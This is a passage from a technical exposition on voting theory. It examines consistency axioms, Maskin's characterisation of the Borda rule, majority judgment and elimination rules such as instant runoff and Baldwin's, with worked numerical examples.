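The argument supports consistency only for what the ballots are evidence about. Condorcet assumed that voters judge each pair of alternatives correctly more often than not, and Young showed that the most likely ranking is then Kemeny's. Choosing the alternative most likely to be best can still violate consistency. Suppose that all six rankings of three alternatives are equally probable at first, and that each pair on which a ballot disagrees with the correct ranking halves the ballot's probability. The probability that a is best is the probability of abc plus that of acb. In the nine-voter example from the previous section, a is twice as likely as b to be best given the ballots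 of the group of three, and all three alternatives are equally likely to be best given those of the group of six. Yet given all nine ballots, b is more likely than a to be best, by odds of 11 to 8.

This happens because "a is best" covers two rankings, abc and acb. Support for a comes mainly from abc among the three voters and from acb among the six, while support for b comes mainly from bac in both groups. A supporter of Condorcet can therefore accept the whole estimation argument and still reject consistency for winners.

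Similarly, Conitzer and colleagues show that instant runoff with suitable tie-breaking produces the most likely rankings under some model, provided that the number of voters has an upper limit. But its winners can violate consistency with only 26 voters.

Real elections often fail to meet the assumptions:

- *There is a correct answer.* This is plausible when search engines rank pages by relevance. But if voters simply want different things and are looking for a compromise, there may be nothing for their ballots to estimate.
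- *Voters err independently.* Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, reports that some 90% of voters in Australian Senate elections tick a single box for a party's list. A thousand ballots that follow the same list are not a thousand independent signals. Step 2 needs independence only between the two groups, so shared errors within a ward do no harm when one combines whole wards. But the axiom applies to every division of the voters, including those that separate people who follow the same list.
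- *The probabilities are known and the same for everyone.* If voters' reliability has to be estimated from the ballots too, "a is best" covers many possible levels of reliability. Step 2 can then fail for the same reason as in Condorcet's model.

### Pooling observations

A very similar axiom appears in the theory of inductive inference. In *Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003) consider someone who ranks possible outcomes by plausibility from past cases. Their combination axiom is the pairwise form of consistency, with cases in place of voters and outcomes in place of alternatives. For example, if x is more plausible than y given each of two disjoint databases, the axiom requires x to be more plausible than y given both together.

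The conclusion is also similar, in that each case gives each outcome a number and the outcome with the higher sum is more plausible. *Second-order Inductive Inference* (O'Callaghan, 2019) restates the other axioms. The rankings must be complete and transitive, and enough copies of one database must outweigh any other, as in Young's continuity condition. A diversity axiom replaces neutrality, since possible outcomes, unlike candidates, need not be treated alike. It requires that for any four outcomes, each of the 24 possible orders arises from some database. O'Callaghan shows that fewer orders suffice if the rankings can also be extended to a new kind of case without becoming intransitive.

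Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed the combination axiom, explain in *Simplicity and likelihood* (2010) why it can be too strong. They compare a simple theory with a more complex one that fits the data better. Suppose the complex theory loses 3 points for its complexity but gains 2 points over its rival for its fit to each of two databases. The simple theory is then ahead by 1 point on either database alone, but the complex theory is ahead by 1 point on both together, because its gain from fit doubles to 4 points while the penalty stays at 3.

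Prior beliefs have the same effect. If someone initially thinks a is four times as likely as b, and each database favours b by three to one, they will still think a is more likely, by four to three, after seeing either database alone. After seeing both, they will think b is more likely, by nine to four.

In voting, such a penalty would resemble a fixed number of votes that a proposal must win to replace the existing law. A neutral rule cannot handicap one alternative in this way, so the example is a better objection to pooling theories than to pooling ballots. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the penalty by replacing the combination axiom with a weaker one, recombination. Suppose the data can be divided into two parts so that *a* is at least as plausible as *b* in both. Recombination requires that no other division of the same data into two parts make *b* at least as plausible as *a* in both and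 strictly more plausible in one.

Consistency can fail even as a rule for combining evidence. Suppose that a common disease usually causes one of two symptoms, and a rare disease causes both. Two observations of the first symptom suggest the common disease, and so do two observations of the second. But if we divide the same four observations into two pairs with one of each symptom, both pairs suggest the rare disease. Consistency would then require the four observations together to favour each disease over the other, which is impossible. Adding up a separate score for each observation misses the information in the combination of symptoms. Ballots can also be informative in combination, for example if their agreement with one another indicates how reliable the voters are.

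Simpson's paradox is another apparent counterexample. Berkeley famously admitted a higher percentage of men than of women overall, although most departments admitted a higher percentage of women. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that one applicant's result is no evidence of whether the university favours men or women, so their model does not apply. Voters do compare the alternatives directly on their ballots, so this defence of the axiom also applies to voting.

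### Winning every district and losing the election

A more practical argument for consistency is that inconsistent rules can embarrass the people who run elections. A candidate might win every district and then lose when officials count all the ballots together. The loser's supporters could point out that every district had chosen their candidate. Whoever chooses whether to count the districts separately or together could also change who wins.

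Consistency prevents conflicts between district results and the overall result only when every district elects the same candidate. Suppose two candidates compete in three districts of nine voters each. One candidate wins two districts by five votes to four and gets no votes in the third. Under any rule that follows the majority, that candidate wins most of the districts but loses the election by 17 votes to ten. Any system with districts can produce such conflicts, so the argument for consistency is stronger if the districts often all choose the same candidate.

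In *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?*, Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2012) examine how likely rules that elect the Condorcet winner are to violate consistency, using two standard models of random elections. Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of totals for the rankings is equally likely. Impartial culture produces many close contests. With ten voters and two alternatives, the probability of an even split is about 25% under impartial culture and 9% under impartial anonymous culture.

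If two groups have the same Condorcet winner, so does their union, and a Condorcet-consistent rule elects that alternative in all three electorates. A violation of consistency therefore requires at least one group without a Condorcet winner. With three alternatives and a large electorate, the probability that a group has none is about 8.8% under impartial culture and 6.25% under impartial anonymous culture. For two groups drawn independently, the probability that at least one has none is about 17% and 12%, respectively. If the rule elects a single winner even when there is a cycle, these figures are upper limits on how often it violates consistency among pairs of groups that elect the same alternative. The true rates must be lower, because many unions that include a group without a Condorcet winner still elect the shared winner.

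Both models treat all rankings alike, whereas real voters' preferences have more structure. Laraki cites Song, who found no majority cycle in 115 American instant-runoff elections and only one in 1,022 opinion surveys. If cycles are this rare in districts too, a candidate who wins every district will hardly ever lose overall under a Condorcet rule.

This reassurance does not extend to runoff rules, which can violate consistency without any cycle. In *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* (2010), Courtin and three co-authors proved that every rule that eliminates candidates in rounds by counting points can violate the axiom. These rules include instant runoff and Coombs's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places. They estimated the frequency of violations partly by Monte Carlo simulation of many random elections. The kind of calculation used above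 for Condorcet rules is of little use here, because the condition it would measure is common. With three candidates, a violation requires the two groups to eliminate different candidates first, and under either random model this happens in about half the cases in which instant runoff elects the same candidate in both.

### Majority judgment

Some reformers accept inconsistency because they consider the alternatives worse. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) defends majority judgment, in which voters give each candidate a grade such as Excellent, Good or Passable. A candidate's majority-grade is the highest grade for which more than half of the voters gave that grade or a higher one. The candidate with the best majority-grade wins.

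In 2015 a jury of six used the method to rank students for doctoral fellowships. One student received the grades Excellent, Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good and Passable, which give a majority-grade of Very Good. Another received one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good, which give the same majority-grade. The method ranked the second student higher because that student's grades showed more agreement around the middle.

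The following example with two groups of three voters shows that majority judgment is inconsistent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for a | 3 Passable | 2 Excellent, 1 Passable | 2 Excellent, 4 Passable |
| Grades for b | 1 Excellent, 2 Insufficient | 3 Very Good | 1 Excellent, 3 Very Good, 2 Insufficient |
| Majority-grade of a | Passable | Excellent | Passable |
| Majority-grade of b | Insufficient | Very Good | Very Good |
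| Winner | **a** | **a** | **b** |

The grades themselves satisfy a form of consistency. If two groups both give a candidate the majority-grade Good, more than half of each group rates the candidate at least Good, and at most half rates the candidate higher. The same is then true of the combined group, so its majority-grade is also Good. In the example, the two groups agree on the winner but disagree about the grades of both candidates, so this form of the axiom does not apply.

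Laraki answers the closely related criticism that majority judgment is open to the no-show paradox. Only methods that add up points avoid this paradox while also treating voters and candidates equally and avoiding majority cycles and the influence of losing candidates. Laraki rejects these methods because they are the easiest to manipulate, strongly favour centrist candidates, and need a scale with equal steps between grades. The same reply applies to consistency, because Myerson's theorem shows that neutral, consistent and continuous rules for graded ballots must also add up points.

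The jury's first example illustrates the point about manipulation. The jurors who gave the student Excellent could not have raised the majority-grade by giving a higher grade, even if one had existed, and those who gave Good or Passable could not have lowered it by giving a lower one. Any of these exaggerations would have changed an average.

Favouring centrists is less clearly a fault. Nagahisa criticised the cancellation axiom for the opposite reason, that it ignores the appeal of a compromise. Laraki wants a method that gives moderate candidates a better chance than plurality does but doesn't always elect them.

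Balinski and Laraki also object to majority comparisons, even between two candidates. In an example from Laraki, 40% of voters consider A excellent, 36% acceptable and 24% inadequate. For B, the figures are 36%, 34% and 30%, so A has the better set of grades. Yet 60% of voters may grade B above A, if most of A's supporters prefer A strongly and most of B's prefer B weakly. This is an argument against electing the Condorcet winner, but not against consistency, since any rule that sums points and gives more points for higher grades would also elect A.

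The objection about scales is less decisive than it looks, because the points in Myerson's theorem only have to set how much influence each grade has, not measure merit. But someone still has to decide whether moving from Passable to Good should count as much as moving from Good to Very Good. Majority judgment avoids that decision because it uses only the order of the grades.

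## Consistency only when the groups agree on the whole ranking

Young's consistency applies whenever two groups share a winner, however much they disagree about the other alternatives. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) considers this a very strong condition and replaces it with *ranking consistency*, which requires that if several disjoint groups all produce the same strict social ranking, the top alternative in that ranking is the only top alternative for their union.

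The condition does not apply if either group's ranking contains a tie or if the groups disagree about the order of the losers. Even when it applies, it guarantees only that the top place stays the same. If two groups both rank the candidates abcd, the combined group may rank them adcb.

Instant runoff violates Young's consistency but satisfies this condition. If it gives two groups the same strict ranking, it eliminates the alternatives in the same order in both groups and, as shown earlier, in their union. The 26-voter example is not a counterexample, because instant runoff ranks the losers differently in the two groups.

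### Rules that satisfy ranking consistency

Maskin knows of no ranking rule in actual use that violates the condition, and of very few in the literature. The following rules satisfy it:

- Scoring rules satisfy it because points add up. So do approval voting and range voting, in which voters grade each alternative on a numerical scale, although neither is strictly a ranking rule in Maskin's sense because they use more than rankings.
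- Coombs's rule and Baldwin's method satisfy it for the same reason as instant runoff. Baldwin's method eliminates the alternative with the lowest Borda total in each round.
- An ordinary runoff between the top two is the same as instant runoff for three alternatives. With more, all those that miss the runoff are tied, so the ranking is never strict and the condition never applies.
- Copeland's method satisfies it if one counts only victories. When m alternatives have different numbers of victories, these must be m−1, m−2, ..., 0, so each alternative beats all those below it. Majorities that every group shares persist in the union. (The violations of consistency that Conitzer and colleagues found for Copeland's rankings therefore depend on ties.)
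- Kemeny's rule satisfies it for any number of alternatives.
- Ranked pairs and minimax satisfy it only for three alternatives. Ranked pairs accepts majority comparisons in order of their margins and skips any that would complete a cycle. With three alternatives, both methods ignore the narrowest majority in a cycle, as Kemeny's rule does.

Majority judgment, which is not on Maskin's list, fails even this weak condition. In the previous section's example with six voters and two alternatives, both groups rank a above b, but their union ranks b above a. Since there are only two alternatives, the groups agree on the whole ranking, and the condition applies.

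### Maskin's theorem

Maskin assumes a continuum of voters, so that only the share of voters casting each ballot matters. Under this assumption, a continuous ranking rule that accepts every profile of strict ballots satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda rule.

Continuity here means that if a ranks at least as high as b in every profile of a sequence, and the shares in those profiles approach a limit, then a also ranks at least as high as b at the limit.

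*Positive responsiveness* extends a condition that May used for two alternatives. If some voters raise a relative to b, a must not fall relative to b in the social ranking. If a and b were tied and a positive share of voters switch from preferring b to preferring a, a must move ahead of b. Maskin states this only for profiles in which every voter ranks a or b first, because plurality would otherwise violate it.

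*Modified independence* relaxes Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. If, in two profiles, each voter keeps a and b in the same order with the same number of alternatives between them, society must rank a and b the same way in both. Arrow's condition applies even when the number of alternatives between them changes.

Maskin illustrates the difference with two pairs of profiles, here with totals per 100 voters:

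| | Ballots | Rule | Totals for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, before | 40 abc, 35 bac, 25 cba | Plurality | **40**, 35, 25 |
| Pair 1, after | 40 abc, 60 bac | Plurality | 40, **60**, 0 |
| Pair 2, before | 45 abc, 55 bac | Borda | 145, **155**, 0 |
| Pair 2, after | 45 acb, 55 bac | Borda | **145**, 110, 45 |

In the first pair, 25 voters move c from the top of their ballots to the bottom. On every ballot, a and b stay next to each other and keep their order, so modified independence requires a rule to rank them the same way before and after the change. Plurality reverses their ranking, but the Borda rule puts b ahead of a by 20 points both times. Maskin modelled this example on the 2016 Republican primaries, with Trump as a, Kasich as b and Rubio as c.

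In the second pair, 45 voters move c up between a and b. No voter changes their ranking of a relative to b, but the Borda order of a and b changes, which violates Arrow's condition. Modified independence permits this because the number of alternatives between a and b has changed in those 45 rankings.

Maskin defends the modified condition on the grounds that it still prevents vote splitting. He calls a candidate c a spoiler if b beats a when everyone ranks c last, but a beats b once some voters move c to the top. Modified independence rules out this reversal because such a move never puts c between a and b. But in the second pair, b wins when everyone ranks c last and loses after c moves into the middle. In a broader sense, c is a spoiler there too, and the condition excludes only the kind Maskin defines.

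### Modified independence does most of the selecting

Almost every voting rule that has been proposed satisfies ranking consistency, and most familiar rules also satisfy anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Maskin writes that modified independence distinguishes the Borda rule from the other familiar rules that satisfy these four axioms.

If one assumed Young's full consistency, the rule would have to be a scoring rule, and modified independence would identify it as the Borda rule almost at once. The ballots abc and bac tie a with b, because swapping the two names leaves the same ballots. Replacing bac with cba keeps b immediately above a, so by modified independence a and b must also tie on abc and cba. There a scores s1 + s3 and b scores 2·s2, and these totals are equal only when the gaps between successive scores are equal. The same equation followed from cancellation for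 these two ballots.

Maskin's theorem is therefore informative mainly because it requires much less consistency. Without full consistency, one cannot assume that the rule counts points.

### The proof on a single cycle

Suppose first that all voters have one of the ballots abc, bca and cab. Let q be the share with bca.

1. If each ballot has a third of the voters, anonymity and neutrality again tie all three alternatives.
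2. The ballots abc and cab both place a immediately above b. By modified independence, it makes no difference to a and b how the remaining voters divide between these two ballots. So a and b tie whenever q is 1/3.
3. If q falls below 1/3, some voters have switched from preferring b to preferring a, and positive responsiveness puts a ahead. If q rises above 1/3, b is ahead.

The Borda rule gives the same result. Alternative a leads b by one point on a share 1 − q of the ballots and trails by two points on the remaining share q, so its average lead is 1 − 3q. With three ballots abc and two bca, q is 2/5, and b ranks above a although a majority prefers a to b.

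This part of the proof uses neither ranking consistency nor continuity. On these three ballots, the order of a and b also determines the gap between them, so modified independence is the same as Arrow's condition. The Borda rule therefore satisfies Arrow's independence on the same ballots that make majority preferences cycle.

Gendler (2024) goes further in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, showing that for finite electorates with these three ballots, anonymity, neutrality and modified independence allow only the Borda rule, its reverse and the complete tie. Young's axioms without faithfulness allow the same three rules.

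### Where the general proof uses ranking consistency

When voters can cast any of the six ballots, symmetry does not settle every Borda tie. For example, if three of 12 voters rank the alternatives acb, five bca, two abc and two cab, each alternative has 12 Borda points, but no renaming of the alternatives leaves the profile unchanged.

The profile divides into two symmetric parts. One consists of three acb and three bca ballots, where swapping a and b changes nothing. The other contains each ballot of the cycle twice. Alternatives a and b tie in both parts, so Young's consistency, in its pairwise form, would immediately make them tie in the whole. Ranking consistency does not apply to ties, so Maskin has to turn the ties into strict rankings.

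1. Where necessary, move c to the bottom of a ballot from the top. This does not affect how a and b compare, since c is not between them.
2. In each part, shift a tiny share of voters in a's favour, so that both parts have the strict ranking abc. Ranking consistency now applies and puts a at the top of the whole.
3. Shift a tiny share the other way, so that both parts have the strict ranking bac. Now b is at the top of the whole.
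4. Let both shifts shrink to nothing. By continuity, a ranks at least as high as b in the original profile, and b at least as high as a, so they tie.

The same method works for every profile of three alternatives in which a and b have equal Borda totals. By modified independence, only four shares matter for a and b: how many voters put a one place above b, two places above, one place below and two places below. If the Borda totals are equal, these shares are always a mixture of those in four basic groups:

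- abc, bca and cab;
- acb, cba and bac;
- acb and bca;
- abc and cba.

In each group, a and b are tied by symmetry, though the last group also requires modified independence. The procedure above extends the tie to every mixture.

It remains to show that the rule agrees with Borda when the totals differ. Suppose a has more Borda points than b, but the rule does not rank a above b. If voters gradually switch from preferring a to preferring b until the Borda totals are equal, then by positive responsiveness the rule ranks b strictly above a. This contradicts the requirement that the rule tie a and b when their totals are equal.

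### Another rule for three alternatives

The argument on one cycle determines how the rule treats voters whose ballots are abc, bca or cab, and also how it treats those whose ballots are acb, cba or bac. It does not determine how to combine the two sets of voters. Gendler found rules that combine them differently and satisfy every axiom in Maskin's theorem except ranking consistency.

Let p be the share of voters whose ballots belong to the first cycle. Let L1 be a's Borda lead over b among those voters, and L2 its lead among the others. One of Gendler's rules ranks a above b when

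(2 + p)·L1 + (3 − p)·L2 is positive.

With equal weights this would be the Borda rule. Here, each voter in the larger set gets a greater weight. The result is always a ranking, because each alternative has its own total score. Modified independence holds because the gap between a and b determines which cycle a ballot is in. If a is one place above b or two places below, the ballot is in the first cycle. The constant 2 makes the rule satisfy positive responsiveness, since a change in the weights can then never outweigh the gain from moving up.

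Gendler evaluates the formula for 31 voters, of whom 19 put a one place above b, four put b one place above a and eight put b two places above a. Group 1 below has these numbers. A second group of 31 voters shows how the rule violates ranking consistency. To avoid fractions, the Borda points from each cycle are multiplied by twice the size of the whole group plus the number of voters in that cycle.

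| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot abc | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Ballot bca | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Ballot bac | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Ballot acb | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Voters in first and second cycle | 27, 4 | 4, 27 | 31, 31 |
| Weights of the two cycles | 89, 66 | 66, 89 | 155, 155 |
| Borda totals for a, b, c | 42, **43**, 8 | 38, **40**, 15 | 80, **83**, 23 |
| Scores under the other rule | **3646**, 3643, 712 | **3382**, 3376, 1243 | 12400, **12865**, 3565 |
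| Ranking under the other rule | abc | abc | bac |

In the first group, a gets 38 Borda points from the first cycle and 4 from the second, so its score is 89·38 + 66·4 = 3646. Alternative b gets 35 and 8 points, for a score of 3643. The rule therefore ranks a first even though b has more Borda points.

Both groups agree on the strict ranking abc, and each gives extra weight to the cycle in which a does better. In their union the cycles are equally large, so the extra weight disappears and b comes first.

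Maskin's paper cites a version with 6 in place of 2, which makes the weights more equal. That version still differs from the Borda rule on some profiles, but both rank b ahead of a in the first group.

### A fourth alternative makes ranking consistency unnecessary

These rules exist only when there are exactly three alternatives. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more alternatives and finitely many voters, the only rules satisfying modified independence, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda rule, its reverse and the complete tie. Of these, only the Borda rule satisfies positive responsiveness as Maskin defines it. The result also holds for infinitely many voters, where positive responsiveness excludes some pathological rules as well.

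With a fourth alternative, d, the gap between a and b no longer determines which cycle the order of a, b and c belongs to. On the ballots bcad and bdac, b is two places above a, but removing d leaves bca and bac, which belong to different cycles. A rule that satisfies modified independence therefore cannot give the two cycles different weights.

Four ballots show how the proof uses the extra alternative. A positive number means the first alternative is that many places above the second, and a negative number means it is below.

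| Ballot | a against b | b against c | a against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| bdac | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| cdab | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| adbc | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dcba | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each lead of a over b is matched by an equal lead of b over a, so a and b tie by symmetry and modified independence. For the same reason, b ties with c. Since the result must be a ranking, a also ties with c, although their gaps of 1, 3, −2 and −2 do not cancel in pairs. The gaps do add up to zero, as the Borda rule requires for a tie. By linking comparisons like this, Gendler shows that equal Borda totals always produce a tie, and then that only the difference in Borda totals matters.

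Transitivity can thus replace ranking consistency in Maskin's proof. The weak form of consistency is a necessary axiom in Maskin's theorem only when there are three alternatives.

### Finitely many voters

Maskin uses the continuum of voters in two ways. It guarantees that a rule passes through a tie when support shifts gradually from one alternative to another, and it allows shifts as small as the proof requires. In an electorate of 31, the smallest possible shift is one voter, so support can jump from one side of a tie to the other. Maskin's continuity condition also excludes no rules there, because a finite electorate has only finitely many profiles and none can approach another.

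Maskin therefore left open whether the theorem extends to finite electorates. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, show that it does. They replace continuity with a robustness axiom, which requires the social rule not to be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. Given Gendler's result for four or more alternatives, such an axiom matters most when there are three.

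### Do gaps in rank measure intensity?

Modified independence allows a rule to treat "a, then c, then b" as a stronger preference for a over b than "a, then b, then c". One objection is that ballots do not show how strong a preference is. One voter might think all three alternatives are nearly equal, while another thinks a is excellent and the others are terrible. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan object that scoring rules assign utilities of an arbitrary form to ranks and assume that all voters share them.

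Maskin answers with an argument about averages. Suppose an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the three alternatives. A voter's utilities then come from an exchangeable distribution, meaning that any three values are equally likely to belong to a, b and c in any order. Call the values r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If the voter ranks c between a and b, the utilities of a and b differ by r − s. If c ranks below both, the difference is r − t, and if c ranks above both, it is t − s, both of which are smaller than r − s. So, on average, a voter who ranks c between a and b cares more about the choice between them than one who ranks c above or below both.

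For three alternatives, the argument supports the Borda rule more closely than Maskin's inequality suggests. When c is not between the other two, it is equally likely to be above or below them, so the average difference is half the sum of r − t and t − s, which is (r − s)/2. So a gap of two places represents, on average, exactly twice the difference that a gap of one place does, whatever the distribution. With four alternatives, this ratio depends on the distribution.

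The argument requires ignorance of the distribution. With the exponential utilities discussed earlier, the best scores are 3, 1 and 0, which modified independence forbids. Maskin answers that an observer who knows only that the distribution is exchangeable cannot tell whether the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and third. This justifies treating the two gaps alike when society chooses a rule in advance, but not once there is evidence about voters' utilities.

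One could instead ask voters how strongly they feel, but Maskin considers the answers impossible to check. If someone claims to prefer a to b, one can test the claim by offering them the choice, but no such test exists for intensity. Choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel even with two alternatives, when majority rule gives them no reason to misstate a ranking.

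Nitzan and Nitzan favour majority rule over the Borda rule even when Borda points count as a measure of intensity. They compare what each method disregards. In the example with three ballots abc and two bca, majority rule ranks a above b and ignores b's lead of 7 Borda points to 6, a loss of 1/7. The Borda rule ranks b above a and ignores a majority of three to two, a loss of 1/3. Nitzan and Nitzan find that the expected loss is smaller under majority rule. This conclusion depends on weighting the two losses equally, which a supporter of the Borda rule need not accept.

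A more practical difficulty is that candidates can choose whether to stand. In the second pair of profiles above, suppose that c is a close ally of a with almost the same programme. The 45 voters who rank acb may prefer both allies to b, in which case c's place in the middle is no evidence of how strongly they prefer a to b. Yet c's presence changes the Borda winner from b to a, although 55 of the 100 voters rank b first. Maskin points out that exchangeability can hold before anyone knows who the candidates are, even if the actual candidates later turn out to differ. But if parties nominate extra candidates because this helps them under the Borda rule, the alternatives between a and b are no longer there by chance, and their number is poor evidence of intensity.

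## Consistency limited to last place or to finitely many classes of profiles

Ranking consistency applies only when the groups agree on the whole ranking. Two other versions also weaken Young's axiom. One applies it to last place instead of first place. The other divides all profiles into finitely many classes and applies the axiom only to groups whose profiles are in the same class. Instant runoff satisfies both versions, and both still lead to rules that add up points.

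### Agreement about last place

*Bottom consistency* requires that if two disjoint groups both place at least one same alternative last, their union places last exactly the alternatives that both groups place last. This is Young's equation with losers in place of winners.

Under instant runoff, the last-placed alternative is the one with the fewest first places in the first round. First places add up across groups, so instant runoff satisfies bottom consistency. In the 26-voter example, where instant runoff violates Young's consistency, c is eliminated first in one group and b in the other. The groups have no last-placed alternative in common, so bottom consistency, the weaker axiom, does not apply.

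A second condition, *bottom independence*, extends this to the other places. It says that removing the last-placed alternatives from all ballots leaves the order of the rest unchanged, so the rule has to cover shorter lists of alternatives too. Suppose five voters have the ballot acb, four have bca and three have cba. There are three ways to turn first places into a ranking:

| Method | Steps | Ranking |
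|---|---|---|
| Order by plurality totals | a has 5, b has 4, c has 3 | abc |
| Remove the loser and recount | c goes out, then b leads a by 7 to 5 | bac |
| Take out the winner and recount | a comes first, then c leads b by 8 to 4 | acb |

Ordering by plurality totals violates bottom independence, because a ranks above b when c is on the list and below b when c is not. Instant runoff, which removes the loser and recounts, satisfies it by construction. But bottom independence does not restrict how a rule picks its losers. For example, a rule could run a complete elimination on the reversed ballots to find a single loser, remove it and start again.

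Together, the two conditions imply ranking consistency. If two groups have the same strict ranking, they share a last alternative, so the union's ranking puts that alternative alone in last place. When that alternative is removed, both groups still have the same strict ranking of the rest, so the argument repeats until every alternative is ranked.

### Elimination by repeated scoring

Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, study rules that return sets of rankings. They prove that if such a rule is anonymous, neutral and continuous at the bottom, then it satisfies bottom consistency and bottom independence exactly when it repeatedly eliminates an alternative with the lowest score. Continuity at the bottom is Young's continuity condition applied to last place.

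The proof is short because it relies on Young's theorem of 1975.

1. By bottom independence, the whole ranking follows once we know which alternatives come last on every possible list.
2. Choosing the last-placed alternatives is itself a choice rule, with losers as its "winners". It is anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous.
3. By Young's theorem, this choice rule gives points by rank and selects the highest total. If we change the signs of the points, it selects the lowest total instead.

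The scores for different numbers of alternatives need not be related. A rule could use Borda's points when four alternatives remain and count first places when three remain.

Freeman and colleagues then add one condition at a time to single out particular rules:

- *Baldwin's rule*, which uses Borda's points, is the only one that always ranks a Condorcet winner first.
- *Coombs's rule*, which eliminates the alternative with the most last places, is the only one that adopts any ranking submitted by more than half of the voters.
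- *Instant runoff* is the only one that is independent of clones, given two mild conditions that exclude perverse and trivial scores. Clones are alternatives that stand next to one another on every ballot, and independence means that replacing an alternative with several clones does not affect the result.

Baldwin's rule fails the clone condition on the ballots abc, abc, bca and cab, where it elects a alone. If the clones a and d replace a, so that the ballots become adbc, dabc, bcad and cadb, then b and c tie for the lowest Borda total. If b is eliminated, d is eliminated next, and a and c then tie at two votes each, so c can win. Under instant runoff, when a clone is eliminated, its first places pass to the other clones, and the rivals' counts stay the same.

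Rules that add points once are monotonic, but Smith showed in 1973 that rules that eliminate candidates repeatedly are not (setting aside scores that treat all places alike). Suppose six voters have the ballot abc, six have bca and five have cab. Instant runoff eliminates c, and a beats b by 11 votes to 6. If two of the bca voters move a from last place to first, instant runoff eliminates b instead, and c beats a by 9 votes to 8.

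### Picking winners first

A rule can also fill the ranking from the top, as in the last row of the table above. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, characterise this family by reversing the theorem on elimination. Reversing all the ballots, eliminating losers and then reversing the resulting ranking gives a rule that picks winners first. For example, instant runoff becomes the rule that repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest last places and puts it in the highest free position. The reversed versions of bottom consistency and bottom independence, together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and unanimity, therefore characterise the rules that repeatedly pick a winner by points.

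The equivalent of bottom consistency for first place is Young's consistency for choice sets. These rules choose the winner as ordinary scoring rules do, and the method of filling the ranking affects only the lower places. None of them therefore always ranks a Condorcet winner first, whereas Baldwin's rule does. In simulated elections, Boehmer and colleagues found that eliminating losers was better at identifying the best candidates, while picking winners first was better at keeping weak candidates out of high places.

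Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, calls the conditions on first and last place "technical and unconvincing". Bottom consistency is hard to defend on its own. The argument for it is that two groups who agree on the worst alternative should still agree when they combine. The same argument applies to the best alternative, but elimination rules violate that version of the condition, so a supporter needs some reason to treat last place differently.

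Lederer's alternative is a condition on whole sets of rankings. If every ranking that one group returns is also among those of the other group, the union must return exactly the first group's rankings. All the rules in both families satisfy this, although ties make them fail full consistency for sets of rankings, as the earlier example with two groups of ten showed for instant runoff. (Boehmer and colleagues at first wrote that the rules satisfy the full version.)

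Lederer singles out instant runoff by combining this condition with anonymity, neutrality, continuity, a form of bottom independence and *minority protection*. Under minority protection with m alternatives, an alternative ranked first by more than 1/m of the voters must not come last. Five of the 12 voters in the table rank a first, which is more than a third, so a must not come last. Baldwin's rule and Kemeny's rule both violate this by returning cba.

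### Baldwin's rule and two versions of Nanson's

Baldwin's rule is one of several that apply Borda's points in rounds. Goto and Nakada compare three such rules, all of which recalculate the Borda totals for the remaining alternatives in every round.

- *Baldwin's rule* removes the alternatives with the lowest total.
- *The strict Nanson rule* removes all alternatives below the average, and stops if all totals are equal.
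- *Nanson's rule* removes all alternatives at or below the average.

Alternatives eliminated later rank higher, and those eliminated in the same round are tied. Marquette, Michigan, used a rule of this kind in municipal elections until the complexity and cost of counting led to its repeal in 1933.

An alternative's total is above the average exactly when its sum of margins is positive, so we can work with these sums. Goto and Nakada use the following ballots to show that no rule of this kind satisfies full consistency.

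| | Six voters | Twelve voters | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 3 abc, 2 bca, 1 cab | 4 acb, 4 bac, 4 cba | |
| a against b | 4–2 | 4–8 | 8–10 |
| a against c | 3–3 | 8–4 | 11–7 |
| b against c | 5–1 | 4–8 | 9–9 |
| Sums of margins for a, b, c | 2, 2, −4 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −4 |
| Baldwin's ranking | **abc** | three-way tie | **bac** |

Among the six voters, Baldwin's rule removes c, which has the lowest sum, and a then beats b by four votes to two. The twelve voters form a pure cycle, so all sums are zero and everything ties. Consistency would then require the rule to return abc for all 18 voters together. The rule again removes c, but b now beats a by ten votes to eight.

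The cycle has no effect while all three alternatives remain, because its margins cancel in the sums. Once c is removed, the cycle leaves a majority of eight to four for b over a. Bottom consistency still holds, since c is last both among the six voters and among all 18.

### Young's axioms applied to each round

Freeman and colleagues assume that Baldwin's rule elects the Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada derive this from five conditions, two of which are weaker versions of axioms for the Borda rule. Neutrality and cancellation are the same as for the Borda rule, and bottom independence makes the rule eliminate candidates in rounds. *Weak faithfulness* requires only that, when there is a single voter, that voter's favourite not come last.

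Their version of bottom consistency is weaker than the one above. Alternatives that both groups place last must still be last in the union. Others may join them, unless both groups have the same last-placed set or one group ties all the alternatives.

These conditions imply that an alternative with a positive sum of margins is never last. For three alternatives, the argument is as follows.

1. As in Young's proof, only margins matter and pure cycles have no effect, so the sums of margins determine which alternatives come last.
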